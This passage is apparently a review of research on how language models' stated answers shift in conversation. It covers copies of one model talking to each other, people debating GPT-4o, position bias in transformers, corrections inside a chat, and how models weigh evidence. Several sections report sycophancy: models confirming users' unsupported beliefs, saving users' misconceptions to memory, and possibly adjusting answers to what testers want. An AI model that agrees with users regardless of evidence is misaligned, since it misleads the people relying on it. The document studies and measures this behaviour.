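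The conversations also changed the models' answers to questions about the world. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed each conversation in the model's context, then gave it two surveys of beliefs. Models rated the world as better, safer, more enticing and more alive than before, which moved their ratings closer to the average of 5,171 adults. They also agreed more strongly that nature is conscious and that morality is relative, and less strongly that the world works mechanically. The instructions alone had some effect, but the conversation changed more answers. The two copies had brought in no outside evidence about nature or morality. Like the models that had just summarized a political book, these models may simply have continued in the tone of the preceding text.

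The end state varies between versions of a model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of tests with 200 conversations per Claude model, lists consciousness as the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Claude Opus 4 (about 35%). For Claude Opus 4.6 it was performativity (about 46%), and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (about 50%). The 35% for Opus 4 is not directly comparable with the figure of over 90%, because these tests used various opening instructions and counted each conversation's main topic, while the higher figure is the share of conversations that followed a certain path.

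Models also settle on different positions when given a topic to discuss. Ko and Geiping had two copies of the same model discuss 20 controversial policies for 20 turns, without assigning sides, and after every turn asked each copy how far it supported the policy on a scale from 1 to 5. Each model stabilized at its own level, with Grok 4.1 staying above the midpoint of 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 staying below it. The copies did not become steadily more extreme, which is evidence that models left to talk don't always amplify their initial leanings. But if a policy question has a true answer, two models that read the same opening statement and settled on different views can't both have converged on it.

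A model's final replies depend partly on which model it talks to. Ko and Geiping represented each reply as 384 numbers that capture aspects of its content and style, then compared the final replies of mixed pairs with those of same-model pairs, this time with assigned sides. On average, the mixed partners ended 23.6% closer together than the same two models did when each talked to its own copy. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way toward its partner's usual end point, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only 27% and tended to draw its partners into commenting on the conversation itself. Much of this movement is imitation of style, and Grok 4.1's replies could become similar to its partner's while the two still disagreed. Even so, someone who wanted a particular kind of answer could make it more likely by choosing which model joins the discussion.

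### What makes simulated agents agree

Whether two agents converge depends on how much weight each gives to new arguments and how firmly it holds its starting view. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets researchers set both. A separate program extracts the arguments from each message, rates their strength from 0 to 1 and calculates the agent's stance. The language model then writes a reply to match that stance.

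The calculation multiplies the odds by 1 + (strength × uptake) for each new argument in favor and divides them by the same amount for each new argument against. With an uptake of 1, an argument of strength 0.8 multiplies the odds by 1.8, or 2.6 decibans. With an uptake of 0.2, it multiplies them by only 1.16, or 0.6 decibans. A second setting, called anchoring, does the same for the arguments the agent started with. If two arguments on the same side are nearly identical, only the stronger one counts, so repeating a point in new words should have little effect.

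In one test, an agent that initially strongly favored compulsory voting (about 0.93 on a scale from −1 to 1) heard counterarguments for 15 rounds. With GPT-4o-mini writing the replies, it ended at 0.81 when uptake was 0.2 and at −0.49 when uptake was 1. When two agents debated, open-minded pairs moved closer together, a stubborn agent pulled an open-minded one toward its side, and stubborn pairs kept more of their disagreement.

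Agents also converged less when the language model had to revise its own stance. Pairs started 1.5 points apart. Those that used the program ended 0.53 points apart, while those simply told to reconsider after each message ended 1.12 points apart. Agents can agree more without being more accurate, so this doesn't show that the program's agents reasoned better. The experiments show that agreement can follow from the settings alone. Yang and colleagues stress that the changes in stance largely reflect the rule they imposed, and that how language models revise beliefs by themselves is a separate question.

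When the same calculation was applied to records of 2,495 people in online discussions, no single setting fit everyone. About 55% ended with the opinion they started with. Among those who changed their opinion, 542 moved in the direction of the arguments they had read and 400 moved against it.

### A model and a person

In a conversation between a person and a model, one may change position more readily than the other. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 US adults and assigned each of them one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some participants read a fixed statement against their own view and could search the web. The others debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to argue against the participant's view and, for some participants, also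 gave it their personal information and initial opinion.

The table shows how much opinions changed on average on a five-point scale, regardless of direction. The researchers asked the model for a rating at the end, with the whole conversation in its context.

| Condition | Change in person | Change in model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | none |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot with personal information | 0.93 | 1.48 |

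In the study by Jiang and colleagues, debating a chatbot changed people's opinions little more than reading a fixed opposing statement did, and the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that people's opinions barely shifted while the model moved substantially toward them, which understates how much people moved. In the standard chatbot condition, the average gap between person and model shrank by 1.75 points, from 3.46 to 1.71. The model's change accounts for at most 1.19 points of this, so people must have moved toward the model by at least 0.56 points on average.

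The model's shift is also hard to interpret because GPT-4o started from an assigned position rather than its own. The user may have swayed it, or it may have drifted back toward the answer it would have given without the instruction. It mostly moved toward the middle of the scale and did not cross to the other side. A useful control would be a conversation of the same length in which the user agreed with the assigned position or discussed something else. If the model still moved toward the middle, the user's opinion would not be the cause.

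The gap between the model and the person narrowed without the two trading places in 133 of the 166 debates. The model moved further in 89 of these and the person in 36. Personal information seemed to make the model move more, but the difference of 0.29 points could be due to chance. The model changed its expressed stance after about 40% of the user's logical appeals, and about as often after their emotional appeals and personal stories. Participants noticed that the model had moved closer but underestimated how much.

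If a person takes the model's agreement as independent support, the two can strengthen a belief that neither has evidence for. In the urn model, a person might start with three marbles for a claim and two against, and add one for the claim each time the model agrees. Five agreements would raise the person's belief from 0.60 to 0.80, even if the model agreed only because the person had expressed that view. In discussions between copies, chance determined which answer gained, and the average stayed the same. Here the belief moves in a predictable direction because the model's replies depend on what the person already thinks.

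In *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested ways to limit such reinforcement in a pilot study. They created nine simulated users and ran a 12-turn conversation with each under three conditions. One used periodic grounding, meaning repeated interventions during the conversation. Another gave the model a safety-minded persona once, and the third had no intervention. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 then scored how far the model had confirmed the unsupported belief, from −1 to 4.

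Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). It did no better than the single instruction, as the 0.03-point difference between them could easily have been zero. A developer might get the same benefit from the simpler method, although nine simulated users are too few to rule out a modest difference. The scoring was not fully blind. Liu and colleagues removed the intervention prompts before scoring, but a program could still identify the condition from the model's style 56% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Each conversation received a single score, so the comparison does not show whether the model's support for the belief grew from turn to turn.

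In real chats, one misunderstanding tends to follow another. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) examined logs from WildChat and Bing Chat for messages that dealt with a misunderstanding. In WildChat, these made up 12% of first turns, but 30% of second turns that came after another such message. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. Smooth exchanges also tended to follow each other. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones by leaving confusing text in the context, but a request difficult enough to cause trouble at every turn would produce the same pattern. Replaying the conversations without the first misunderstanding would help separate these explanations. A similar test could show whether a model's early agreement with a user makes later agreement more likely.

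## Evidence from inside the model and what a changed answer shows

Experiments that compare replies can show that pressure or the order of evidence changed an answer, but often not why. Part of the reason is how language models process text. Researchers have also looked for causes by blocking a model's access to particular words or adding new evidence after it answers.

### Why position matters in a transformer

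Most current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers and revise these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's list. A rule called the causal mask limits attention to the token itself and the tokens before it. The model predicts the next token from the list at the last position.

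If a witness statement comes before an alibi, the model can use the statement when it processes the alibi, but not the other way around. It can use both only when it processes later text, such as the user's question.

Early tokens gain extra influence when a network has several layers. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and all earlier ones. After one layer, each token contributes a third of the last token's list. The second layer averages the three lists from the first. The first token makes up all of its own list, half of the middle token's and a third of the last token's, so its share of the last token's list rises to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61%.

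Transformers also have residual connections, which add the result of attention to each token's existing list. The last row of the table shows the result if each layer takes half from the existing list and half from attention.

| Network | Share of first token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
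| Two layers, with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The result with residual connections is a small version of a common pattern in which the beginning and end of a text influence the model more than the middle does. Position encodings, which mark each token's position, can also bias the model toward nearby text.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a network with only attention and a causal mask, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. A preference for nearby text counteracts this. If attention falls by about 10% with each extra token of distance, the most influential token is about 95 positions back in a 10-layer network and about 190 back in a 20-layer one.

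In experiments on small networks, deeper networks favored early items more, even when the training data favored no position. But the networks did best at both ends of the text only when the correct answers in training had also been at both ends. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* describes the study as discovering the mechanism behind position bias, but also names training data as a contributor.

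Real models do not end up attending only to the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, added residual connections to the analysis, which reduced the average distance between predicted and measured influence from 0.62 to 0.09 across 30 combinations of model and dataset. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the same pattern of strong influence at the ends and weak influence in the middle in a Qwen2 network, both before training, when its weights were random, and after. Chowdhury says training or redesign might still overcome this pattern.

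*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) also found position effects in three models with state-space or recurrent designs, so causal attention can't be the only cause. The architecture also doesn't determine whether earlier or later evidence has more influence, since transformers showed primacy in some of the biology tests and recency in the guilt ratings. The last tokens in a chat usually belong to the question, so the advantage of the final position doesn't directly apply to the last piece of evidence.

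### Whether order effects are unavoidable

*Bias by Necessity* presents three theorems as proof that models with a causal mask must have order effects. They establish much less than that.

The theorem on primacy assumes that a model's output depends on both the content and the position of its tokens, so for at least one input, some reordering must change the output probabilities. Any useful model meets this condition, because it has to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". The theorem does not show that swapping two witness statements must change a verdict, or that the earlier statement would have the advantage.

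Another theorem states that an irrelevant number shown before a question must influence the answer. The proof shows that the number affects the model's internal state, but later steps in the model could discard that information. For example, a transformer whose last step always produces "yes" satisfies the theorem's assumptions but gives the same answer whatever the number is. The paper also estimates the minimum influence at 3.2 nats (a unit of information), although a yes-or-no answer can carry at most 0.69 nats.

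The third theorem concerns the computation needed to remove order bias by averaging over every possible order, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of items grows. One method that needs less computation is to sort the evidence alphabetically before the model reads it, so that every order produces the same input. Reordering the items would then have no effect, though some might still benefit from their place in the alphabet, and a user could exploit that by changing the items' first words.

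Developers can also change the transformer itself. *Set-LLM* (2025) proves that a modified mask and position encoding make the output independent of the order of items in a set. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives all items the same starting position and blocks attention between them, which should remove order effects apart from rounding errors. However, *RoToR* (2025) explains that isolating items prevents the model from interpreting one in light of another. A method called PINE avoids this problem by treating each item as if it were the last, so that it can attend to all the others.

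*The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) proves a narrower impossibility result. A simplified transformer with a causal mask cannot restore a shuffled list to its original order, because some item would have to move to an earlier position, and a position cannot draw on later ones. The task becomes possible if blank tokens follow the list, since the model can use them as workspace. The researchers conjecture that written reasoning helps models partly by providing such a workspace.

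Tests of recent models also suggest that position effects can become small. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in multiple-choice exam questions. Averaged over four ways of prompting in English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 20.7 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. But with one of those prompts, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Extended reasoning reduced the gap for DeepSeek-V3.2, and the researchers describe models that reason this way as nearly immune. The gap between positions can miss order effects that cancel out across questions.

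### What remains after a correction

The causal mask also prevents a correction from changing how the model processed the original statement. If a user asks for a hotel room on Friday and later changes the day to Saturday, the representation of "Friday" at its original position does not change, and the model has to determine which day now applies.

Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied what happens inside a model when a user changes a detail during a conversation about an everyday task. They used two collections of conversations, MultiWOZ and SGD, and tested eight models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, with about 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. In 304 cases where a user changed a detail, simple classifiers could still read the old value from the model's internal state at the point where it was first mentioned. They were right 87% to 90% of the time, compared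 with 50% for guessing. Just before the model acted, classifiers identified the current value only 48% to 58% of the time. The larger models often chose correctly even when the classifier failed, so the information must have been present in some other form.

Dokme and Heck tested whether an old mention of a value still affected the answer by masking it, or blocking later tokens from drawing on it. For each model, they built 214 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same value in the same place, and only a closing remark determined whether it still applied. Masking the mention lowered the odds of that value against its rival by an average of 64 decibans if it still applied and 27 decibans if the user had replaced it. Masking random text of the same length had almost no effect.

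Some of this influence may be harmless. Even if a model has settled on Saturday, hiding the word "Friday" makes the model less likely to write it. Cases in which a model wrongly used the old value are better evidence of harm. Dokme and Heck reran these cases with the old mention masked, which corrected 17 of 28 errors (61%) by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 47 of 121 (39%) by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Masking random or unrelated text corrected only 7% to 11%.

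They also tracked how much the models relied on the original mention of each value over the next four turns. In the turn with the correction, all eight models relied more on the mention of the new value. Four turns later, Llama-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and OLMo-32B relied more on the mention of the old value, and the other four models showed no clear difference. The models that relied more on the old mention may not have been returning to the old value, because if later turns repeated the new value, they could read it there and rely less on its original mention.

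The models often failed to use the right information even when the context contained it. Dokme and Heck wrote a small program that used a model's internal state and the user's messages to correct the model's database searches. Averaged over five models, it raised the share of exactly correct searches from 31.8% to 62.1%. A user who has corrected an important fact may get better results by starting a new conversation that contains only the correct version.

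### The same answer, held more or less firmly

Two contexts that lead to the same answer now can lead to different answers after the same new evidence. If two people start by treating every bias of a coin as equally likely, and one sees one head in two tosses while the other sees 20 heads in 40, both should give heads a probability of 0.5. After one more head, the first should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

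*Same Answer, Different Future* uses this difference to measure how firmly a model holds a prediction. In the main test, one prompt listed 64 tosses in order, while another gave only the numbers of heads and tails. An ideal reasoner would treat these as the same evidence. The researchers then added the same 16 new tosses to both prompts and compared how much the old and new tosses affected the model's estimate. From this they calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth to the model, which should be 64 for both prompts.

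The table shows the results when the models answered without reasoning and the question was how likely the next toss was to land heads.

| Model | Worth of the list, in tosses | Worth of the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 32 |
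| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 |

Most models gave the old evidence too little weight, and the largest were no closer to 64 than the smallest. For the six smaller models, the researchers also selected prompts where the list and the summary had led to almost the same first estimate. In five of the six, the estimate then moved by clearly different amounts after the new tosses, depending on whether the model had seen the list or the summary. Four models' estimates moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list, while Qwen3.8-27B's moved 2.5 times as far after the list as after the summary.

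The form of the question mattered too. When asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, Qwen3.5-397B gave the summary the weight of only 9 tosses instead of 25, although the two questions have the same answer apart from the scale.

Reasoning largely solved the problem. When Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B reasoned first, they wrote down the old counts and added the new ones. They then gave the 64 tosses as much weight as 58 to 67 tosses should have, whether they were listed or summarized. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 treated both forms as worth about 64 tosses, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times as much weight as the list.

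The researchers propose that the models keep no running count of their evidence and instead re-estimate it from the text each time they answer. To test this, they altered the internal state of some models to produce the prediction that a different list of coin tosses would have caused. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, 16 new tosses removed at least three quarters of this change, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. The effect of a real list faded less. But Qwen3.8-27B kept the artificial change about as well as a real one, so the explanation may not apply to every model design. All these tests used coin tosses, which are much simpler than the evidence in most conversations.

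### Explanations for a changed answer

Suppose a model says a drug probably doesn't cause dizziness, and 20 turns later says it probably does. The new answer could be a revised estimate, agreement with the user, part of a role the model is playing, random variation, or a guess at what a tester wants to see.

The replies alone may not show which explanation is right. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three proposed forms of sycophancy in 948 situations. A classifier using only the replies identified the form 57.8% of the time, although the model's internal states separated the three forms perfectly.

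Random variation is the easiest explanation to test. Experimenters can ask the question many times, each from a fresh copy of the same conversation, and compare the answers with those given after a neutral conversation of equal length. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, collected 20 replies per question. They note that always taking the model's most likely reply can hide an effect, because a model that gives in 20% of the time would seem never to do so.

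Experimenters can test for compliance by removing the user's opinion and keeping the evidence. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines agreement as sycophantic only if the model would have answered differently without the user's opinion. Experimenters can also attribute the opinion to a third person or change the tone of the request. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), agreement fell from 93% when the prompt sounded like a casual chat with a friend to 5% with neutral wording and 2% with expert wording. If the model's answer about the drug changed back under neutral wording, the trial results in the conversation would be unlikely to explain the original change.

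*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) also requires a model to respond when the evidence changes. But it doesn't allow claims of authority to have any effect, which seems too strict if the authority is a pharmacist giving an opinion about a drug.

Role-play is harder to rule out, even with access to the model's internal state. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern in Gemma 3 27B's internal state that distinguished true from false answers. The researchers then replayed conversations in which the model claimed to be conscious or to have spiritual powers. The pattern still worked for general facts, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, so false answers looked more factual than true ones. Scripts written by another model had a similar effect, while a science fiction story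 presented as fiction had a much weaker one. The researchers consider this consistent with the model playing a role that the conversation suggests.

A useful check for role-play is to give the model the evidence in a new context, without the rest of the chat. The changed answer should remain if it depends on the evidence and change back if it depends on a role. The new context should include any good argument the model worked out during the chat, because a sound revision might otherwise disappear too. A milder version of the check would be to show the model the old chat as a transcript between two strangers.

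Experimenters can check whether a model is guessing the answer they want by hiding the question in an ordinary task. For example, they might ask it to write a patient leaflet about a drug and see whether it warns of dizziness. If the model's stated answer about the drug changed but the leaflet didn't, the model might be responding to the test, although a single action is a rough measure of belief. Geng and colleagues report that changes in models' actions align with changes in their stated beliefs. Experimenters can also vary features of the test that are unrelated to the evidence, such as whether it asks for an extra rating halfway through. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about the answer's format from the user's objection to the original question, and slightly changed its wording. Qwen2.5-3B then gave in to the objection 19.0 percentage points more often, and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points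 less often.

The wording of an objection can matter even more. Three small models adopted the user's answer 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often when the user named that answer than when the user only said the model was wrong. Two experiments on pressure may therefore produce different results because only one included a specific answer for the model to adopt.

A revised estimate should survive all these checks and also respond to new evidence. If the model then reads about a large trial that found no dizziness, the probability it gives to dizziness should fall by the same amount whichever answer the user prefers. A changed answer can also have more than one explanation. If a model's estimate moves 3 decibans when it reads a study and 8 when the user also insists on the conclusion, the insistence accounts for the extra 5.

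### How long the effect lasts

A conversation influences a model only while its text, or a memory made from it, is in the context. *Same Answer, Different Future* hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from later positions, which left only about a third of the list's effect on Llama-3.1-8B's prediction. Most of the false answers that models gave after a claim was repeated also disappeared in a new conversation.

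Memory features can make the influence last longer. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes "persistent sycophancy", in which a model saves a claim it accepted from a user and relies on that note in a later chat, without access to the original conversation. The paper introduces a benchmark of 1,600 tasks, some of which test whether the claim carries over to a different subject. Strongly instructing the model not to save such claims reduced later failures to the level of a single-session comparison.

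A memory can also distort the conversation it came from. In *Recalling Too Well*, sycophancy rates were up to 40% higher with memory systems than when the model could read the earlier chat. The systems tended to save the user's misconception and leave out the context that corrected it. If a user says that antibiotics cure colds and the model explains why they don't, the memory might record only the user's belief. *MemSyco-Bench* compares memory systems with both the full earlier text and no memory, which helps separate the effect of the memory system from that of what the user said.

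Models can give even an accurate summary too little or too much weight. The coin experiments suggest that one model might give a note recording 64 observations as much weight as 13 new ones, while another might give it as much weight as 107. A memory that preserves the model's current answer could therefore make that answer too easy or too hard to correct later.

Changing a model's answer in one chat doesn't change it for other users, unless they share the same memory or a developer later trains a model on the conversation. To check whether a memory caused an answer, a user can delete that memory or turn the memory feature off, then ask again in a new chat.
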